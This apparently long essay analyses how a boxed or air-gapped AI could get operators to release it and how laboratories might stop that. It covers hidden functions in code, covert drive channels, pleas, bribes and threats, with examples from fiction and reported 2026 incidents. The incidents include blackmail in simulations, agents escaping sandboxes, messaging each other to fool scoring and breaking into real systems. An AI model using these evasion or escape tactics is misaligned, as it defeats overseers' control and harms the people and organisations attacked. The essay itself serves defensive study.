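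The people who found the drives were students and staff on an open campus, with no rule against plugging in a drive and no reason to expect an attack. Trained operators would surely do better, but the finders were not unusually ignorant about computer security. Most of them were trying to help, so training them to resist temptation would not have addressed their motive. Sixty-eight per cent of those surveyed took no precautions. Five people either sacrificed a personal computer or used the university's equipment to protect their own, and for the university the second is worse than no precaution.

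### When the deceiver starts inside

Unlike the deceivers in all of these attacks, who were outside and wanted to get in, a boxed AI would want to get out. This difference makes some parts of deceiving operators easier and others harder.

An outside attacker must first get code to run on the isolated machine, and usually has to write that code in advance with little knowledge of the network. About half of the frameworks in ESET's review could only send information out, so the attackers could not correct a mistake. A boxed AI is already running on the machine, and it can see how its operators react to one explanation and offer a better one the next day. It also does not need to hide a file among others or leave a drive in a car park, because the operators ask it for files and carry them out themselves.

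An air-gapped AI cannot practise an attack the way a government's hackers can. The hackers can buy the same equipment as their target and test an attack for months, while the AI may have to guess what software is on a researcher's laptop. The AI's operators also know exactly where its files came from, unlike someone who finds a USB drive on the pavement. They can keep a copy of everything it writes and switch it off if they find something wrong.

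Size also makes it harder for the system to send out a copy of itself. A large model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, while a program that sorts a table takes up a few thousand bytes. A limit on outgoing files would make it hard to send the weights, but it would not stop a small program that gave the system control of a laptop through a slower channel. ESET found frameworks that exchanged commands and replies with isolated machines using only the drives that people carried back and forth. An isolated system could in principle use drives the same way to send commands to a laptop outside and receive its replies.

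The standard defences are designed to stop malicious code from entering an air-gapped system. ESET recommends disabling USB ports wherever possible, cleaning every drive before it goes into the system, and preventing programs from running directly off a drive. To contain an AI, a laboratory would need to take the same precautions on the connected side with every drive that comes out. Even then, a virus scanner may miss a program the AI has just written, because scanners work largely by recognising code or behaviour that resembles malware their makers have seen before.

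### Acting only on what operators can check

One defense is for operators to act on the system's claims only if they can check them for themselves. This is good advice against most kinds of deception, and following it takes little effort.

False reports and impersonation concern facts about the human world that people can check outside the system. If the system says that the director approved a connection, the operator can telephone the director. If it reports that a test passed, a colleague can run the test again on a machine the system has never touched. The programmer who received the false denial in October could have looked for the monitor in the code. These checks take no special ability, only the habit of checking and a method the system does not control. Two of Vinge's researchers look for such a method when they walk down an airless tunnel and talk with their helmets touching, so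 that no microphone can hear them. The mind is probably still listening through the dust at their feet, but a real laboratory could reasonably rely on the telephone.

Staff can deal with a fault that may be feigned without finding out whether it is real. They can shut the machine down, replace it with one they trust and diagnose the fault later. This costs money and may lose some work, and staff will be tempted to skip it after repeated genuine faults.

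Outputs with a hidden function are much harder to detect, because the evidence is inside the output and the operators may be unable to read it. Tests will usually miss the hidden part. Reading the code helps if the reader is at least nearly as skilled as the writer, but even that may not be enough. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) that secretly added a back door to one of the programs it processed. The back door did not appear in that program's source code, and after one further trick, the compiler's source code showed no sign of it either. A laboratory that let its oracle improve its programming tools would face the same difficulty whenever it used those tools to check the oracle's work.

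Operators may also learn less from catching a deception than from catching an attempt at persuasion. If an oracle begs a researcher to release it, its aim is obvious, but an extra function in a program looks like a bug, and staff see bugs every day. Suppose that reviewers catch nine out of ten hidden functions. If the laboratory shuts the system down the first time they catch one, the system has a 10 per cent chance of getting one through. If they correct each one as a bug and carry on, the chance that at least one gets through is 88 per cent after 20 attempts. OpenAI could not tell, even from its own records, whether its agents in October were evading their monitors or being overzealous. A tired reviewer with a few hundred lines of code is unlikely to be able to tell a deliberately hidden function from a bug.

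Operators can avoid part of this problem by favoring questions whose answers people can check, such as proofs, but this doesn't always help them decide whether to release the AI. A contributor to the forum thread on isolated AI suggested that the AI could earn its release by overwriting itself with a "provably friendly AI and a proof of its friendliness". Someone replied that they would accept this if they could verify the proof. But even a verified proof would show only that the new AI met some mathematical definition of friendliness. People would still have to judge whether the definition matched what they meant by the word, and if the AI had supplied it, any deception would be in that definition.

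Operators who can't check an oracle's output can still limit what it can affect. They can run its programs only on machines that are also isolated, or ask it to explain the method and have a programmer write a new version by hand. A laboratory that wanted a better way to sort its tables could work like this indefinitely and lose only time. Isolation can't be kept up for a new drug or a new kind of computer chip, because these are useful only outside the laboratory, to people who will know even less about them than the operators did.

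## Operators moved by sympathy, reward or threats

An operator may also knowingly connect a system to the internet. They might pity the system, be fond of it, want something it offers, or fear what it will do if they refuse. Checking the system's claims gives little protection in these cases, because the operator already understands what the connection does.

People who run a secure system may have their own reasons to breach its security. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who looked after computers for the US National Security Agency, copied secret files and gave them to journalists because he thought the agency's surveillance was wrong. An air-gapped AI could also give its operators a reason, since it can plead, offer rewards and make threats, and can learn which of these works on a particular person.

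### The moral argument for release

An operator acting from conscience might reason like this:

1. The system can suffer.
2. Keeping it isolated harms it.
3. The operator can end the harm by connecting it.
4. The operator therefore ought to connect it.

Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI has experiences. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many pleas from prisoners, so a model could beg convincingly whether or not it felt anything. A denial is also weak evidence, because companies train their models in how to talk about themselves. *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) found that about two-thirds of 300 Americans gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having experiences, and that people who used it more rated the chance higher. Operators would use their system every day, so they may be especially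 likely to believe it has experiences. In a survey of AI researchers, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), the median respondent gave a 25 per cent chance that an AI with experiences would exist by 2034.

Even if an air-gapped AI suffers, connecting it to the internet may not help. A human prisoner misses friends and daylight, but a system that has never had an internet connection may not want one. Its suffering might come from its tasks, the prospect of deletion, or something nobody has thought of. Release could even make things worse, since strangers might copy it and do what they liked with the copies.

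An operator who worries that the system is suffering could try to help it without connecting it to the internet. They could ask the laboratory to give the system different tasks, or to stop the computer and keep the weights. A stopped system presumably feels nothing, and the laboratory can start it again if it turns out to be safe, but may never be able to recall a system that has escaped.

Even if all three premises are true and nothing milder would help, the conclusion does not follow, because a being that can suffer may also be dangerous. A health authority may quarantine a person with a deadly infection, even though that person has full moral standing. The argument covers only the harm to the system, but the operator would have to weigh that against the harm the system might do to everyone else.

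The comparison with quarantine has limits, because quarantine ends and the patient has doctors and can usually appeal. The danger would not excuse a laboratory that kept a suffering system for years with nobody responsible for its treatment. An operator who saw this and had nobody to tell might also decide that connecting the system to the internet was the only way left to help it. Letting staff take such worries to someone who can change how the laboratory treats the system is therefore a security measure as well as a kindness.

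### Ava and Caleb

Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) is about an operator who accepts something like this argument. Caleb Smith, a programmer at a search-engine company, wins a week at the remote home of its chief executive, Nathan Bateman. Nathan has built Ava, a robot with a woman's face and a visibly mechanical body, and keeps her locked in an apartment there. He asks Caleb to judge whether she is conscious.

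Garland told Scientific American that someone who checked the script had objected to calling Caleb's test of Ava a Turing test, which needs blind controls. He therefore wrote a speech explaining that Ava would pass a Turing test and that Caleb's test is the next step. It examines whether Caleb believes in her even though he can see that she is a machine.

Caleb and Ava talk every day, and she seems to fall in love with him. Ava can cause power cuts, which disable Nathan's cameras and lock the doors, and during one of them she warns Caleb that Nathan is a liar. Caleb sees that Nathan drinks too much and is cruel to Ava and to Kyoko, his silent companion. Then he learns that Nathan means to upgrade Ava after the test and wipe her memory. He gets Nathan drunk, steals his security card and finds recordings of earlier robots that Nathan had also held captive. He promises Ava that he will get Nathan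 drunk again and reprogram the doors to open in a power cut.

Nathan has been listening through a battery-powered camera. He tells Caleb that Ava only pretended to care for him, and that he chose Caleb because his emotional profile made him likely to help her. The real test was whether she could get him to do so. Nathan thinks he has found out in time, but Caleb had suspected the surveillance and has already reprogrammed the doors. Ava cuts the power and walks out. Kyoko, another robot, stabs Nathan in the back, and Ava kills him with the same knife. She covers her mechanical body with skin from the earlier robots, leaves Caleb locked inside, and takes the helicopter meant to fly him home.

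Caleb has a fairly good moral case. Nathan imprisoned Ava and planned to erase her, and if she is conscious, Caleb was right to think he was rescuing someone. But he never asked what she would do once she was out. Ava's affection was probably false, but the facts that moved him most were true, so he could have checked them all and still opened the door.

Nathan's mistake matters more to a laboratory. He sensibly wanted to measure whether Ava could win over a susceptible person, but he used a real door that one person could unlock. He would have gotten the same result if the door had led to a second locked room.

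### People who tried to help a chatbot

Garland decided that Ava would succeed, so the film doesn't show how often people would do what Caleb did. A few real cases give a better idea of what such people are like.

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing the language model LaMDA for biased speech, concluded from his conversations with it that it was a person. LaMDA had told him that being switched off would be like death. He took his claim to his managers, who rejected it, then brought in a lawyer for the model and published a transcript. Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and later fired him. LaMDA was primitive by the standards of 2026, yet it persuaded a trained tester who knew how such models work. But Lemoine used his access to publicise his claims about LaMDA. Nobody has suggested that he tried to copy the model out of Google, and one of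 his main demands was that the company ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it.

In the summer of 2025, James, a technology worker in upstate New York, came to believe that ChatGPT was alive and decided to move it out of OpenAI's reach. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that he spent $900 on a computer for this and kept it secret from OpenAI, which he feared would shut the chatbot down. Gold's *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* adds that ChatGPT advised him on what to buy and where, and gave him commands to paste into the machine. James told his wife that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa, and ChatGPT praised the cover story, adding that "it buys us time."

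After nine weeks James had something he now calls "very slightly cool". It could not have been ChatGPT, because the weights were on OpenAI's servers and he could not copy them. His lack of access protected OpenAI, but an operator at an air-gapped site might have that access. James had no history of delusions. He now thinks that an early conversation about sentient AI started the chatbot role-playing without his noticing. If so, the system was not trying to escape when he tried to rescue it.

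He stopped when he read a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto whom ChatGPT had convinced that he had made a great mathematical discovery. Brooks had recovered after putting the claims to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini. Both men needed an outside view, which is harder to get at a secret site, where staff are not allowed to describe their work to friends and have no other chatbot to ask.

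In a lawsuit filed in March 2026, Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini drew his son Jonathan, who was 36 and going through a divorce, into a delusion that ended in his suicide. According to the complaint, Jonathan thought the chatbot was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). Fortune (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that he believed he had been chosen to free the AI from "digital captivity". He allegedly went to the airport area armed with knives to intercept a truck, which never came. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) adds that the chatbot allegedly sent him to steal a medical mannequin that it called its body. Google replied that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play, and that Gemini had told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times.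 However, the lawsuit alleges that when he asked the chatbot in August whether they were role-playing, it told him no.

Some users have also tried to spread a chatbot's persona. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez collected posts from people who shared prompts meant to recreate the same persona in other people's chatbots, often at the persona's suggestion. These posts can't show how common the behaviour is, or how much of it is play.

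OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. At that rate, about seven of the roughly 10,000 people who could in theory use Microsoft's air-gapped model for the intelligence agencies would show such signs in any given week. Most of them would not think of rescuing the model. People with security clearances are also not a random sample of the public, although Lemoine and James would probably have passed a screening interview.

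### Attachment to GPT-4o

People can also become attached to a system without having any view on whether it is conscious. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

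Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user, a student, told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Of those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship, and 29 per cent mentioned users' rights. Wu's percentages are rough because GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, sorted the posts.

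The posts came from 6,270 accounts, or about one for every 130,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Attachment strong enough to make users campaign therefore seems rare, though many attached users presumably never posted. Not all insiders share this attachment. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who wrote that he hoped GPT-4o would die soon.

The campaigners openly asked for continued access, which is very different from smuggling a model out of a laboratory. But they did get a company to reverse its decision to withdraw a model, at least for six months. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. The model doesn't need to intend this. GPT-4o's users organised the protest themselves because they liked talking to it.

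Wu found that posting rose sharply when OpenAI announced the retirement and peaked around the day it happened. Caleb also acts when he learns that Nathan will wipe Ava's memory. A laboratory should expect its operators' sympathy to be strongest just after it schedules a deletion, and it can make a rescue seem less urgent by keeping the model's weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

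### Reward, and a word Wintermute cannot know

A system can appeal to an operator's sympathy without offering anything, but a bribe has to be worth something to the operator. An isolated system has no money to send, but it can offer useful answers. It might give an operator in debt a profitable trading strategy, then suggest that it could do more with a connection. A promise of a reward after release is worth much less, because the operator would have no way to enforce it. People outside can offer operators money without the system being involved. For example, a foreign government that wanted the model could offer an operator a million dollars for a copy.

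In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI called Wintermute recruits people to free it from limits its builders wired into it. Wintermute belongs to the Tessier-Ashpool family and wants to merge with the family's other AI, Neuromancer. An international police force called Turing exists to stop AIs from outgrowing such limits. To remove Wintermute's limits, a hacker has to break through the software that guards the two AIs while someone speaks a word to a terminal in the family's orbital villa. Wintermute doesn't know the word and can't learn it, even if someone tells it.

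Wintermute therefore needs people, and it influences each of them differently. Case is a hacker whose former employers poisoned him, damaging his nervous system so that he could no longer work. Wintermute pays for the operation that repairs him, but has the surgeons leave sacs of the same poison in his arteries, which will slowly dissolve unless he finishes the job in time. Molly, a hired fighter, works for money. A recording of a dead hacker's mind agrees to help if someone will erase it afterwards. A Rastafarian community in orbit lends a ship and a pilot because its elders believe Wintermute's voice is prophecy. Armitage, who leads the team, is a personality that Wintermute created in the mind of a mentally broken army officer. When the officer's original personality returns, Wintermute kills him.

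It also kills three Turing agents who arrest Case. Before they die, one of them asks him what his price was. She tells him that "for thousands of years men dreamed of pacts with demons" and that such pacts have only now become possible.

3Jane, a daughter of the family, knows the word, and neither money nor poison gets it out of her. She gives it to Case after he tells her that he has no idea what will happen if Wintermute wins, but that something will change. The two AIs merge, and Case spends most of his fee on a new pancreas and liver.

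Wintermute is not air-gapped. It telephones people, moves money and hires surgeons, and an air gap would have taken away most of what it bargained with. An isolated system could still do as Wintermute does and find a different inducement for each person. The password also suggests a safeguard that most real facilities lack, a secret that the system could not use even if an operator revealed it. But the family left the password with one bored woman, who could give it away without anyone else's agreement.

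### Threats

A threat works only if the system can carry it out or the operator believes it can. A system that already controls weapons can threaten openly, as the computer in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) does with missiles. A boxed AI without such weapons has to make a threat that seems possible from inside the box.

In June 2025 Anthropic published simulations in which models found information they could use to threaten people. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known one. A model working inside an invented company read in its emails that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It could accept being replaced or threaten to expose him.

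| Model | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The rates are this high partly because the researchers forced the models to choose between failure and harm. They acknowledged this and said that real deployments usually offer other options. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the aim was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers. The simulations therefore show that models could find and use blackmail, but they are very weak evidence of how often models would do so unprompted in an ordinary office. At least one real case of coercion has occurred. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer to make him reverse his rejection of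 its code.

Later training reduced this kind of misconduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI declining similar temptations at first barely helped. It cut the average rate of misconduct on three tests, including the blackmail test, from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with more such examples. Training on a much smaller set of conversations worked as well, although in these a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

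Kutasov and colleagues think the original models treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. The same model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on new stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. This is progress, but a zero on a well-known test is limited evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly zero after training on situations much like the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Anthropic also accepts that its checks cannot rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action.

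The simulated models could send email. An oracle behind an air gap can't, but it could threaten to reveal an operator's secret to the next researcher who uses the terminal, and that might be enough. It would first have to learn a secret. Office emails in a practice data set could easily contain one, so keeping staff correspondence off the machine removes most of the material for blackmail. The laboratory can also promise to go easy on anyone who reports a threat, whatever the secret is, because blackmail depends on the victim fearing exposure more than breaking the rule.

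### Requiring two people

Institutions that worry about bribed or frightened insiders usually require two people for any dangerous act. In American missile silos, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both. After Snowden's disclosures, the National Security Agency's director announced a two-person rule for system administrators. An advantage of the rule is that nobody needs to know whether an insider might act out of pity, love, greed or fear.

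Suppose that 20 operators work with a system, and that each has a 1 per cent chance in any year of being willing to release it. The chance that all 20 stay unwilling for a year is 0.99 to the power of 20, or 82 per cent. Over five years it falls to 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one becomes willing is 63 per cent. Letting any one person release the system is therefore too risky, even with very reliable staff.

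If release takes two people, at least two operators must be willing in the same year. The chance of this is 1.7 per cent in any one year and about 8 per cent over five years. Requiring three people lowers the five-year chance to about half of one per cent. The willing operators would also have to find each other. Someone who sounded out a colleague at random would have a 99 per cent chance of picking someone unwilling, who might report the conversation.

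These figures again assume that operators decide independently, which is doubtful when one system talks to all of them. Suppose instead that operators are willing only in a crisis, perhaps after managers announce that they will delete the system. If the chance of a crisis is 5 per cent a year, and each operator has a 20 per cent chance of being willing during one, the average is still 1 per cent a year.

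| Over five years | At least one willing | At least two willing in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| Operators decide independently | 63% | 8% |
| Willingness comes in bursts | 22% | 21% |

When operators are won over in bursts, requiring a second person hardly helps, because a crisis that wins over one operator nearly always wins over another. The system could also identify sympathetic operators from its conversations and pass a message from one to the other, so that neither would have to risk raising the idea first.

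This is another reason to have different people talk to the system and control its connections, just as prisons don't give their psychologists the keys. The second keyholder should have no stake in the research, never read the system's answers and see only the written request. The researchers could still try to win over, frighten or bribe the keyholder, but without the system's help. Committee versions of the AI-box game might have shown how well this arrangement works, but nobody played them.

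Even with a well-chosen pair, a two-person rule guards only against the acts it covers. If connecting the network cable requires two signatures but an operator may carry a drive out of the room alone, one person can still breach the air gap.

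## Systems connected without any persuasion

People connect isolated systems, or leave a link open, for profit, convenience or rivalry, or by mistake. In these cases the system has not argued for the connection, lied about it or offered anything in return. An operator who carries a drive out of the room alone, for example, may feel no sympathy for the system or fear of it, and may only want to finish some work at home.

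The line between these cases and persuasion is a little blurred, because good answers give people a reason to connect a system. If a company connects an oracle so that customers can pay to use it, the quality of its answers is part of the reason. But the oracle did not try to influence the decision, and the company would have done the same with any product that sold as well.

Most of the defences described so far do little here. A warden that reads conversations for signs of manipulation would find none. Under a two-person rule, two managers may approve a profitable connection as readily as one would, and the rule can't prevent a connection that nobody has noticed. A laboratory needs someone with the authority to refuse deliberate connections and someone to search for accidental ones.

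### Colossus

In *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, and in the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, rival governments connect the computers they have put in control of their nuclear missiles. In the film, Charles Forbin, who designed the American computer, Colossus, has sealed it inside a mountain with its own power supply so that no enemy can reach it. Soon after the President announces this to the world, Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks for a link to it.

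The President agrees because he hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do, and the Soviets agree too. The machines start with simple multiplication, which amuses everyone, then move on to mathematics that nobody has seen before, and then adopt a language that nobody can read. The two leaders fear that the machines are trading secrets, so they cut the link. The machines demand it back. When the leaders refuse, each machine fires a missile at the other's country, and the leaders hurriedly restore the link. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Soviet oil complex.

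After that, the two machines act as one. They have Guardian's designer shot and keep Forbin under constant watch. Some of his colleagues try to overload Colossus, and it has them executed. Military engineers secretly start to disarm the missiles, but Colossus notices and sets off warheads in their silos. It then tells the world that it is in charge.

Colossus asks for the link but doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the President has his own reason to agree. He and the Soviet leader treat the link as an experiment they can stop. They notice the danger fairly quickly and rightly cut the link, but by then the consequences are more than they can bear.

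The film is a poor guide to what would happen with an air-gapped AI because Colossus controlled missiles before anyone connected it to Guardian. Without the missiles, the leaders could have left the link cut. Forbin had also isolated Colossus only to keep people out, and the sealed mountain kept out its owners as well as their enemies.

Disconnecting a system can be expensive for a company. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their sources of revenue. It adds that when companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each case, such as that the test was contrived. Such reasons are sometimes correct, which is part of the difficulty. A manager who would lose a day's income by disconnecting a system will often accept a plausible reason not to.

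### Demon Seed

In the film *Demon Seed* (1977), based on a novel by Dean Koontz, the scientist Alex Harris has built an AI, Proteus IV, that finds a treatment for leukaemia within days. Proteus asks him for its own terminal so that it can study people, and asks when he will let it out of its box. Harris refuses to give it a terminal or release it, but he has already left it a way out.

But Harris still has a connected terminal in his basement laboratory at home. Proteus finds it and takes over the house, which has automatic doors, shutters and cameras. It traps his estranged wife, Susan, inside. When a colleague comes to check on her, Proteus shows him a false image of her at the door, and kills him when he returns. It uses the laboratory to build itself a body of moving metal plates and forces Susan to bear a child that will carry its mind. Harris eventually realises which terminal Proteus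 must be using and goes home, but he is too late. Proteus destroys itself, and the child survives.

Much of this is absurd, but the terminal is the most believable thing in the film. Harris had it because he liked to work at home. He didn't think about it when he said no, so he left Proteus a connection without deciding to. He would have won the AI-box game, in which only a deliberate release counts, but his firmness made no difference to the outcome.

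### Industrial networks that were supposed to be separate

Power stations, refineries and factories have had Harris's problem for decades. Their owners commonly believed that the networks running the equipment were separate from the office networks, which are connected to the internet.

In 2011, Seán McGurk, who ran a cybersecurity centre at the US Department of Homeland Security, told a congressional subcommittee that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his department had never found the equipment's network separate from the office network. The two networks had 11 direct connections on average, and as many as 250 in the most extreme cases.

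The same year, Eireann Leverett, a student at Cambridge, used a public search engine for internet-connected devices to look for industrial control systems. He found more than 10,000, and only 17 per cent of them required authorisation to connect.

People usually made these connections for sensible reasons. Managers wanted production figures in their offices, manufacturers wanted to maintain their machines remotely, and engineers wanted to fix faults from home at night. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer entered the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio over a contractor's data line that bypassed the firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, so no harm followed.

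McGurk's figures show that an owner's belief in an air gap is poor evidence that it exists. If a site has 11 connections and an inspector has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all of them is only 31 per cent, so the site will probably remain connected after a fairly good inspection. The figures don't show that air gaps are impossible. The companies his department assessed were not a random sample, and many had probably never tried very hard to separate their networks. A connection to an office network also still leaves an attacker some way from the equipment.

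The six researchers in the locked room could trace every cable in an afternoon. A company that trains a large model has a harder task, closer to a refinery's, because its computers fill whole buildings and need constant maintenance, often by people from other firms.

### Why laboratories connect their models

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares first respond to the idea of keeping an AI in a box by saying that developers "won't" do it. They recall that fifteen years ago, sceptics assumed that anyone building an advanced AI would keep it in a box, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares now find "rather quaint". Companies train models on computers connected to the internet, usually rented from cloud providers, and let the models run code. They connect finished models to people's email, photos and calendars because such products earn more. Smaller firms then attach each new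 model to every tool they can.

Yudkowsky and Soares assumed that models at least had no internet access during training. This was no longer true at OpenAI by May 2026, when agents in a training experiment could use the internet through a controlled service, according to the company's technical report on the July incident. OpenAI had a practical reason for this. As 程 (2026) explains in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*, written for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, models have to practise finding information, using websites and operating software, and a training environment without these would be unlike their later work.

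The Decoder describes an earlier OpenAI proposal that AI systems should be able to run offline, isolated from untrusted networks, as one of several measures to stop thieves from stealing a model's weights. A company can take theft seriously and still connect a model it is training to the internet, just as Forbin guarded Colossus against intruders and then let the President connect it to Guardian.

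"They won't" describes well what companies have done when nothing forced them to act differently, but it is too strong as a prediction. In October 2026, after a summer of incidents, OpenAI stopped giving its most capable models internet access during training.

### Anthropic's open connection

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of real organisations.

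These models already had internet access, so they had no barrier to break through. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the access was on without either of them knowing.

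In the most serious incident, the made-up company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the made-up target, found the real company instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so it was available. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

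Anthropic's first search missed some runs. The company later reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone unnoticed until August. The four incidents occurred in seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The runs differed in what the model could reach and what reason it might have to do so, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often a model will use an open connection. But even at this low rate, a laboratory doing 1,000 runs a day would have a break-in about every three and a half weeks.

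Telling the models they had no internet access may have made things worse, because it gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. At first Anthropic thought this largely explained the attacks. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident and made it clearer that the targets were real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

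The harm therefore came from both an open connection and a model reckless enough to use it. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents. It can't yet rely on its models not to use an open connection. In a simulated test based on these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time.

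### OpenAI's software repository

OpenAI deliberately left a link to the internet open when it ran ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit flaws in software. It intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the agents could still install software from a repository that OpenAI hosted, which was connected to the internet so that it could download packages. The technical report says that these controls balanced security and usefulness based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time.

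In July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the repository to reach the internet. They had also worked out how to use the repository to leave each other messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These agents already knew how to produce the answers to their test, but wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

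The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they were able to read 956 secrets stored there.

OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to close the link. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the repository to communicate and to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the repository. They took it offline and restored a rebuilt version with tighter restrictions. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

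No agent asked anyone to restart the tests. Staff presumably restarted them because they wanted the results and thought they had fixed the problem. This is the clearest case from 2026 of people reopening a route for their own reasons, and they did so two days after seeing it abused. The people leading the response did not yet understand what the agents had been doing on the message board. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, and three days later found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

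The link probably seemed harmless because most agents only used it to install software. Agents looked for other uses when they were stuck. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. A laboratory that checks a link while its systems are doing easy work may therefore learn little about how they will use it when they have a task they can't finish.

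### Whether any case needed a persuaded operator

Several other models reached systems outside their tests in 2026. In April, Anthropic disclosed that a researcher had told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message if it succeeded. The model escaped, and the researcher found out from an email. It also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

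In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had given it internet access on purpose. 程 adds that one of Meta's models broke into a real website during testing and changed its database. 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI model in training got through a gap in a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot while working on the ordinary task of identifying a person from clues in a blog.

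| Incident | What people had done | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Left internet access on by mistake | Used the open connection |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym test | Kept a connected repository for convenience | Exploited flaws in it |
| Mythos Preview | Told the model to try to escape | Broke out of the sandbox |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Gave internet access on purpose | Went beyond what the test allowed |
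| OpenAI's training run in September | Left a gap in a filter by mistake | Found the gap |

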